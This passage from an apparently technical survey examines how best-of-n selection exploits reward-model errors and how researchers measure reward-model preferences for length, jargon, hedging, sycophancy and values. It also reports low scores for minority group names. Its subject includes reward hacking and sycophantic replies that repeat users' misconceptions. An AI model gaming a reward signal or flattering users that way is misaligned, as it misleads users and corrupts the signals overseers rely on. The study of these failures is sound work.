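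Hsu and colleagues argue for strong selection when high scores are rare, because gentle weights would seldom select the high-scoring responses. They argue for linear weights when many responses already score near the maximum, because exponential weights can move the output far from the original model for little gain. They call the second case a "heavy tail", which is unrelated to the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

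Hsu and colleagues tested four rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with pools of up to 1,024 responses. Performance often declined in large pools under plain and soft selection, and levelled off early under InferenceTimePessimism, which uses linear weights. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. Part of its advantage may come from comparison with a weaker version of InferenceTimePessimism, because Hsu and colleagues write that rule without its cutoff. If they also ran it that way, poor responses kept some weight that Huang and colleagues' version would have removed.

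The method needs no true utilities during selection, though κ₀ and K need validation. Its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 responses. More fundamentally, κ describes the scores and provides no evidence about whether they are right. Gui, Shao and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores did not help them predict bad selections.

### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block propose a penalty based on the reward model's internal state. They train a second, smaller network to predict the state at one layer, using ordinary responses from the sampling model. This network predicts well on familiar kinds of response and badly on unfamiliar ones. The selection rule subtracts the network's squared prediction error, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward model's score. The authors call the penalty caution because it reverses "curiosity",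 a reinforcement learning technique that rewards high prediction error to encourage exploration.

Training this network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human judgements. Running it at selection time takes about as much compute as another pass through the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block trained it on GSM8K questions and then used it on three tests, with Llama 3.2 3B generating the responses and OASST scoring them. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

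| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the OASST reward model's score raised accuracy at n = 512 by nearly ten points. On the other two tests, the penalty worked best alone, so adding the score made selection worse.

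Format may explain much of this. The instructions asked for the final number after a row of hash marks. One wrong answer without the marks had the highest score of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer with the marks rose from 976th to first. The top-scoring responses also seem to have often ignored the format on BIG-Bench Hard, where their accuracy of 1.7% was lower than guessing would give on many of the tasks. Checking for the marks might have brought some of the same benefit as the penalty.

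The choice of what to predict also matters. When Yu, Wu and Block replaced the reward model's internal state with the output of a random network as the prediction target, peak accuracy on GSM8K did not exceed the 78.9% that selecting by score alone achieved in that experiment. A more accurate predictor did worse than a lightweight one, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

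### Ensembles of reward models

A score may also be unreliable if other reward models score the same response differently. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, usually by averaging them or taking the lowest.

Suppose three reward models score response C at 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 and response B at 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. C has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.8, but B has the higher minimum, 1.7 against 1.2. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between models. Taking the minimum also penalizes disagreement, so one low score can rule out a response.

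The minimum of the members' scores is noisier than their average. If three members have independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, averaging reduces the error variance to 33% of a single member's, while taking the minimum reduces it only to 56%. The minimum is therefore better only if members disagree more about overrated responses than about good ones. It also requires the members' scores to be on comparable scales. Training doesn't fix the level of the scores, so a member whose scores were all three points lower would set every minimum, but the same shift wouldn't change which response has the highest average.

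Neither method removes errors that the members share. If a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all members and the rest is independent, averaging k members leaves

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

of the original variance. With five members, that is 20% if they share nothing, 60% if they share half and 92% if they share nine-tenths.

Reward models built from the same starting model begin with the same internal representation of text, and developers often train them on the same comparisons. Different random seeds change the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data, but every member can still inherit the same preferences from the starting model. If friendliness and competence are hard to separate in that representation, all three members may overrate C, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the high score is correct. Using different starting models should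 reduce this problem, though labelers' biases can still affect every member.

*From Curiosity to Caution* cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it. It also mentions the cost of training several models, since organizations typically train only one for each domain.

### Expected reward or win rate

Theorists disagree about whether plain best-of-n needs replacing when n is chosen well. Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by its expected reward, the average true utility of the responses it returns, and compare the rule with a better model called the comparator. They write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on ordinary responses.

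Their measure of coverage, C, is the comparator's probability of writing a response divided by the sampling model's, averaged over the comparator's responses. If the comparator always gives one answer that the sampling model gives once in 50 draws, C is 50.

With utility between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the comparator by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

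The first term accounts for the chance that the pool lacks a good enough response. The second arises because selection can multiply a response's probability by up to n, so the average squared error on selected responses can be as high as nε². Huang and colleagues construct cases where this harm grows with n.

If C is 16 and ε is 0.01, the bound for plain best-of-n is lowest at about n = 217, where it is 0.22. The bound for InferenceTimePessimism is ε√C, or 0.04. In the worst case, no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor, and plain best-of-n can do much worse even with the best n.

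The gap closes under a stricter coverage assumption, which limits the largest ratio for any response rather than only the average. The largest and average ratios can be equal on right-or-wrong tasks, because a comparator that writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampling model, has the same ratio for every correct answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their experiments found few clear differences.

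Sriraman and Block judge a rule by its win rate in true utility. Their error measure, δ, is roughly the probability that the score and true utility rank two ordinary responses differently. They measure coverage by how much of the comparator's probability remains out of reach when selection can multiply the sampling model's probabilities by at most M. For example, if the comparator gives a response probability 0.3 and the sampling model gives it 0.001, M = 100 reaches 0.1 and leaves 0.2 out of reach.

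If we again ignore constants and logarithms, the shortfall in win rate is at most nδ plus the probability that is out of reach at M = n. The optimality result means that no rule of this kind can improve much on the best balance of these two terms. But nδ grows with n, so over-optimization is still possible.

The coverage assumptions don't explain why the two analyses reach different conclusions, because Sriraman and Block can replace their assumption with one much like C and still find best-of-n optimal. The analyses agree when scores and utilities are all 0 or 1, since expected reward and win rate are then equivalent.

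Expected reward and win rate can diverge when utility comes in degrees, because expected reward counts how much better one response is than another, whereas win rate counts only which is better. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare responses with unusually high utility, and missing them barely affects the win rate. The error measures differ in the same way. A small δ guarantees only the order of the scores, which is all best-of-n needs. A small squared error means that the sizes of the scores are informative, and InferenceTimePessimism uses them.

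Win rate suits a choice between two chat replies when all that matters is which one is preferred, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. If 1% of replies contain dangerous advice, they can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, however much harm they do.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws n responses, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With n = 100 and M = 10, it chooses among the top ten. Its guarantee does not worsen as n grows, because the rule multiplies the probability of returning a response from any part of the ranking by at most about M. They also prove that, in some cases, InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall in win rate can be any number of times larger than this variant's.

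The variant needs no extra network, but the user still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block report no experiments with it. Like the fixed score threshold described earlier, it has a higher KL divergence than plain best-of-n at the same win rate. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't have to hold up as n grows.

### The price of caution

All these rules sometimes pass over the highest-scoring response, which gives a worse result when the score is right. Huang and colleagues found that, with Llama-RM, plain best-of-8,192 did slightly better than pessimism on all three tests, though the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Hsu and colleagues found that linear weights stopped improving results at pool sizes where stronger selection could still improve them.

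The loss is greatest for rare, outstanding responses. Suppose the sampling model writes a brilliant answer once in a thousand draws and the reward model correctly ranks it first. Plain best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Choosing at random from the top 2% of the pool returns it about 5% of the time, even with a million draws. Caution's penalty could also reject the answer for being unfamiliar, because a new kind of good answer can produce a high prediction error just as a new kind of mistake can.

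## How selected responses show what a reward model prefers

The selection rules above are meant to limit the damage from a reward model's errors without identifying them, but the response pools contain evidence of what those errors are. All the responses in a pool answer the same prompt and come from the same sampling model, and the winner is chosen by score alone. If winners tend to be longer than the other responses in their pools, the score rises with length or with something that accompanies it. A reward model "prefers" an attribute only in the sense that responses with more of it tend to get higher scores.

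### From shift to correlation

To measure such a preference, an experimenter draws a pool of responses for each of many prompts, measures the attribute in every response, and subtracts the pool's average from the winner's value. The average of these differences, called the shift, is also the expected difference between the winner and a response picked at random from the same pool. Some attributes are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by the number of characters and layout by the number of paragraph breaks. Researchers often ask a language model to label responses for attributes that are harder to count, such as vagueness.

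A normal approximation gives the size of shift to expect. Express the score and the attribute in standard deviations from their averages for the prompt, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The attribute then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Selection depends only on the score, so the remainder averages zero among winners, just as it does among all responses. The winner's score averages m_n, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The result is

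$$\text{shift} = \rho \times m_n$$

where m_n is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64.

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length. At n = 16, the winners are on average 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53, standard deviations longer than the mean. If replies to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the winners average about 232 words, which is longer than about 70% of ordinary replies. At n = 64, they average about 242 words.

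A correlation of 0.3 would be high for a recent reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. Within a prompt, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10, which implies a shift in length of 0.23 standard deviations, or 14 words in the example above. When they pooled responses to all the prompts in a benchmark, the oldest of the five models had a correlation of 0.61, but that figure partly reflects differences between prompts, which don't affect which response best-of-n returns.

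The approximation is less accurate for attributes that a response either has or lacks. If 90% of responses contain a list and the correlation with the score is 0.3, the formula predicts that 111% of best-of-64 winners will contain one. The exact shift is the covariance between the attribute and n·u^(n−1), the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at score quantile u. This calculation does not assume a normal distribution.

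Looking only at winners also wastes data. With a correlation of 0.1 between score and attribute and pools of 16 responses, the shift needs about 120 prompts to be two standard errors from zero. Correlating score and attribute across all the responses in each pool needs only about 27 prompts to reach the same threshold. The winners are still worth examining separately, because a reward model can behave differently at the top of its ranking. If the shift does not grow in proportion to m_n as n increases, the relation between score and attribute changes somewhere along the ranking.

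### What a shift leaves open

Best-of-n selection cannot shift an attribute that does not vary among the candidate responses. If the sampling model opens every response by praising the question, the selected responses will open with praise as often as the rejected ones, however highly the reward model scores praise.

The experimenter also has to think of the attribute first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine candidate attributes instead. Their search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

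Correlated attributes are a more serious difficulty, because selecting for one also selects for the other. Suppose a reward model gives no weight to length and its score has a correlation of 0.5 with completeness. If length and completeness have a correlation of 0.6, then score and length have one of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The winners at n = 16 are 0.53 standard deviations longer than average, as in the first example, even though padding a reply would not raise its score. A regression on both attributes can separate their effects if the pool contains enough long, incomplete replies and short, complete ones, but not if the two attributes nearly always occur together.

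A shift also doesn't show how large a score gap the attribute produces, because selection uses only the order of the scores. If two replies differ only in length, best-of-n returns the longer one whether the reward model scores it 0.01 or 5 points higher.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can deal with correlated attributes by changing one attribute of a response, leaving everything else alone, and scoring both versions. But a language model asked to lengthen a response usually also changes its wording, which may affect the reward model's score. A protocol called RATE reduces this problem with a second rewrite. A language model adds the attribute to a response, then removes it from the rewritten version, and the experimenter compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both contain the incidental changes the language model tends to make, so the effects of those changes largely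 cancel.

A different kind of control is to score one pool of responses with several reward models, so that any difference between the winners comes from the reward models. This shows which preferences are peculiar to one model, and such peculiarities can arise by accident. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three responses. In the training data, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the second figure exactly, but one learns 99.99% for the first and the other 98.01%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on score gaps, the first model then prefers A to B with probability 99.5% and the second with probability 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) A third model that learned 97.5% for A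 over C and the same 2% for C over B would rank B above A, so best-of-n would return B instead of A.

Reward models also differ systematically. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found significant differences among ten open reward models in the human values they favour.

Changing the sampling model changes which attributes vary and which ones go together. If a preference for long replies appears in pools from several unrelated models, it is less likely to reflect one model's habit of putting its best material in its longest answers. Sampling from other models can also reveal preferences that would barely show in one model's pools, such as a preference for a particular language model's writing style, because style varies little within those pools. Fein and colleagues tested for this preference using 4,800 responses by 24 models.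 They computed how probable each text was under one model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this figure with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models.

### An early experiment on flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used two of these controls in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to study sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That system is long out of date, but the experiment shows how much the conclusions depend on what the selected responses are compared with.

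"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" drew 32 responses to each prompt from an earlier Claude model and used a reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. It measured sycophancy in three ways: whether feedback on an argument became warmer when the user claimed to like it, whether answers moved towards a belief the user had stated, and whether comments on a poem repeated the user's mistake about who wrote it.

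Sycophancy of the second and third kinds fell as n grew, so the reward model favoured responses that were more truthful than the pool's average. Sharma and colleagues also scored the same responses with a variant that used the same network but added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than this variant, so it favoured truth less than the same network could when prompted.

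By contrast, repeating the user's mistakes and giving slanted feedback both became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The starting model and the prompts were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a result from one sampling model may not carry over to another.

They then instructed the sampling model to be sycophantic. For each of 266 popular misconceptions, it wrote 4,096 replies to a user who believed the misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have selected one about 25% of the time, because in those cases the pool contained no better reply. The other 50 or so percentage points come from the reward model's ranking.

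The reward model preferred a sycophantic reply to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates its preference for flattery because the sycophantic replies were also more polished. Each was the highest scoring of 4,096 candidates under a related reward model, whereas people had written the corrections without supporting detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, although it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

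Sharma and colleagues traced part of this preference to the people who supplied the training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a regression to predict the labelers' choices. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though any one feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Labelers also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

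### Edited pairs and human raters

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used edited pairs of answers to compare reward models directly with people. They studied five attributes: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o produce a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, using the RATE protocol. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Paid online workers judged four of the attributes, but three of the paper's authors judged vagueness because the questions required expertise.

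Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, then scored the pairs. They gave the longer answer the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. They scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it at about the same rate. Across all five attributes, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the presence of an attribute had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

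The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used jargon, labelers chose that one 54.4% of the time. Yet people disliked jargon when an edit added it to an answer and changed little else. One likely reason is that jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary responses. The reward models learned from data in which the two went together, which made their effects hard to separate, as they are for an experimenter who looks only at shifts.

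Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them further on edited examples. They took comparisons in which neither response had the attribute, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the originally chosen response as the correct answer. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per attribute changed the results as follows, with ranges showing 95% confidence intervals.

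| Attribute | Change in how often the reward models favour it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had already favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so there was little to correct. Training against structure and sycophancy probably left the models favouring both less often than people do.

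When the team retrained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the rate for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Accuracy on a general benchmark dropped by only about 0.9 points.

Matching how often people choose jargon is easier than matching their individual choices. If two judges independently pick the jargon-laden answer 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, they will disagree on 48.5% of pairs. If the first judge's rate falls to 23%, they will disagree on 34.3%, an improvement of about 14 points. The retrained reward models improved by 15.1 points. They learned to favour jargon less often, but there is little evidence that they got better at telling when people would find it appropriate. The length figures support the same conclusion.

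### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took school-level mathematics problems and gave each reward model a wrong answer and a correct one, both under 200 words on average. They then had a language model pad the correct answer to about 480 words. The oldest reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one at the original lengths, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer after padding, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

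All five reward models penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, they scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one would serve a user better.

To test whether the reward model prefers agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggestion from the user.

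| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Agreement with the user should be near 0% when the user is wrong and near 100% when the user is right. DeBERTa agreed about equally often in both cases. Two of the newer models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, yet one accepted wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the other, so the preference cannot come from the starting model alone.

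Fein and colleagues also tried to remove preferences without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal state over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in the network's internal space. They then subtracted each response's component along that direction before computing its score. In the pools of 64 responses, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of best-of-n from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for agreement with the user, where every reduction in agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other harm. The network's signal for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals that help identify good answers.

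### RewardExplainer

Most of this work begins with a list of suspected attributes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to suggest them. This explainer is given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher. It then writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the difference, such as "restates the question before answering". Another language model tests each description with two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. The explainer is then trained further to produce descriptions like those that passed both tests.

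On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training. Any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the descriptions would pass both.

The edits can also change more than the feature they are meant to test. In one published example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the description was "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The lower-scoring reply was confused and said that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but it also gave the reply a clear, correct answer, which it had lacked. The opposite edit, which moved the same correct statement from the beginning of the other reply to the end, is better evidence. It lowered the score from 7.1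 to 5.8.

He and colleagues distilled 15 general preferences from 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. Many were reasonable, such as answering directly, breaking a procedure into ordered steps and pointing out a false premise. To find preferences that might be faults, they took 50 pairs and kept only descriptions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 grouped these descriptions into six mechanisms. He and colleagues illustrate the mechanisms with an example in which a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the plain reply is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

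| Mechanism | How it changes the plain reply |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Adds a second sentence that repeats the same figure |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by repeating the user's own figure from before the update |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures that the user had not asked about |
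| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

The last two both make the writer sound expert, even though one makes the reply firmer and the other qualifies it. The qualification is an exact confidence level, unlike the vague hedges that Fein and colleagues found reward models penalized.

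The filter can't establish that this mechanism caused the reward model to disagree with the human label, because the labeler may have had another reason for the choice or made a mistake. With only 50 pairs, the six mechanisms are better read as candidates than as a complete list.

The mechanisms did prove useful for retraining. He and colleagues added them to rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done, and kept the pairs in which GPT-4o still judged the chosen response better in substance. This left between 528 and 811 edited pairs for each of three reward models, and they mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained a second copy of each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. Two of the tests measure resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench measures general accuracy.

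| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
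| | ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, more than half of each improvement came from additional training of any kind. The edited pairs added about three points for FsfairX and two and a half for RM-Mistral-7B. For the Skywork model, which began with the highest scores, they added less than half a point on either test of superficial features, and this gain could be noise.

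Training on ordinary pairs made all three reward models worse on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench, by between two and five points. Training on the edited pairs raised two of them above their original scores but left the Skywork model 2.4 points below its own. These results fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that ordinary human preferences favor responses that agree with the user.

### Whether people like the same things

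People sometimes prefer longer and more agreeable replies too, so a reward model that favours them may have learned its raters' preferences accurately. Researchers can test this by giving people and the reward model the same pairs of replies and checking whether the model favours a given attribute more often than people do. By this standard, the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favour length and jargon too much, but not lists or flattery.

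A reward model and the people it is compared with have to judge the same edited pairs. The labelers' choices in the training data are a misleading standard because the labelers were often choosing between an expert's answer and an amateur's, not between two versions of the same answer. By that standard, a reward model that favoured jargon 47.5% of the time would appear less biased toward jargon than the labelers, who chose it 54.4% of the time.

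The test can also overstate how much a reward model's preferences differ from people's. Suppose that in every pair 55% of people would prefer the longer answer. A reward model that had learned this perfectly would score the longer answer slightly higher each time, so it would favour length in 100% of pairs. A majority vote of three raters would favour it in only 57%. Some excess over the human rate can therefore come from turning a mild preference into a fixed ranking, which best-of-n also does. This may partly explain why, in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people were split roughly evenly. It cannot explain the results for length and jargon, because most people preferred the answer that was shorter or had less jargon, and a fixed ranking based on that preference would have moved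 the reward models' rate below the human one.

A reward model that matches its raters' judgement can reproduce their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose between a sycophantic reply to a misconception and a helpful correction. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Best-of-n selection with a reward model that perfectly copied their judgement would still return some persuasive falsehoods.

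## The moral and social values found in reward models

Reward models have to score replies to questions about what is good or important, and their rankings of those replies amount to a set of values. These values may come from the people who compared responses for the training data. They may also come from the starting model, which learned from far more text before preference training.

### Scoring every one-word answer

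A pool of sampled responses contains only what the sampling model tends to write, so it can miss much of what a reward model would rate highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive token search, which needs no sampling model. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of program code.

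Best-of-n would return the highest-scoring token from a pool that contained every one-token reply, but real pools are far smaller. One Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Best-of-n would rarely return either word, because a chatbot would hardly ever give it as an answer.

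How a reward model ranks the common words matters much more. Suppose a sampling model answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 10% of the time. With pools of 16 answers, a reward model that ranks "Love" first will return it almost every time, while one that ranks "Freedom" first will return "Freedom" 81% of the time from the same pools.

### Ten rankings of the same words

Christian and colleagues searched ten open reward models. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often reward models give the better of two responses a higher score, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The table compares two of the models, both trained by the same developer on the same preference data.

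| | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest scores | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | fragments of program code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

The low scores for minority groups are the most troubling result. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below almost every piece of meaningless code, and the Gemma-based model scored "blacks" near the bottom, along with "killers". The name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question, but it should still score higher than meaningless code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of training data meant to discourage harmful replies, so training lowers the words' scores. The developers documented their data too poorly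 for anyone to confirm this.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, this link was significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict common words, so the link may come from the language model that each reward model started from.

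To find out what makes two reward models rank tokens alike, the team correlated the rankings of every pair of models. They then tested whether the correlations were higher for pairs with the same starting model, the same developer, a similar size or a similar place on RewardBench. The starting model alone explained about 27% of the variance. When all four factors were included in one regression, the place on RewardBench accounted for most of the explained variance, and the effect of the starting model was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise procedure still kept both the starting model and the place on RewardBench.

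These factors overlap too much to separate with only ten models. The three largest Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3 and 5 on RewardBench, and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10 and 20. So the 27% measures association, and it could overstate or understate what the starting model contributes.

### Comparison with human rankings

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items. They then had the reward models score the same items as answers to the question of what is the single greatest thing, person or concept ever.

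Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 64% of pairs. Reward models agreed more with each other, with an average τ of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs, but their top-ranked items still varied. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another.

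The site's users ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Computer" fell from about 96th among users to 1,353rd among the models, and "Black people" fell from about 203rd to 6,591st.

The reward models and the users did slightly different tasks. The site shows pictures and doesn't define "higher", so a visitor might rank gravity above love because nothing would exist without gravity. The users were also volunteers and probably unrepresentative. The low average agreement is therefore weak evidence that reward models misjudge what people value. The gap for "Black people" deserves more weight because it matches the low scores for group names in the token search.

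### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" was only an impression from reading lists of tokens. In their 2026 sequel, Christian and colleagues measured it with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists cover agency (pursuing individual goals), with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion (forming and keeping relationships), with words such as "love" and "friends".

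The study used 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with wording changes such as "of all time" instead of "ever". For each version and each of ten leading reward models, the study calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that simply gave high scores to familiar agency words would do so for either question, so the reversal shows that these scores depended on whether the word was offered as something good or bad.

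The difference between the two families had a Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, of 0.40 to 0.43. The families therefore overlap a good deal. If both sets of ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a value from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set about 61% or 62% of the time.

Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in Gemma-based models. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in Llama-based models.

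Christian and colleagues also used a second dictionary, which sorts moral words into five groups. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher for both questions, so those results may reflect how the models score the words in general rather than what they treat as good.

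### Tracing the values to the starting model

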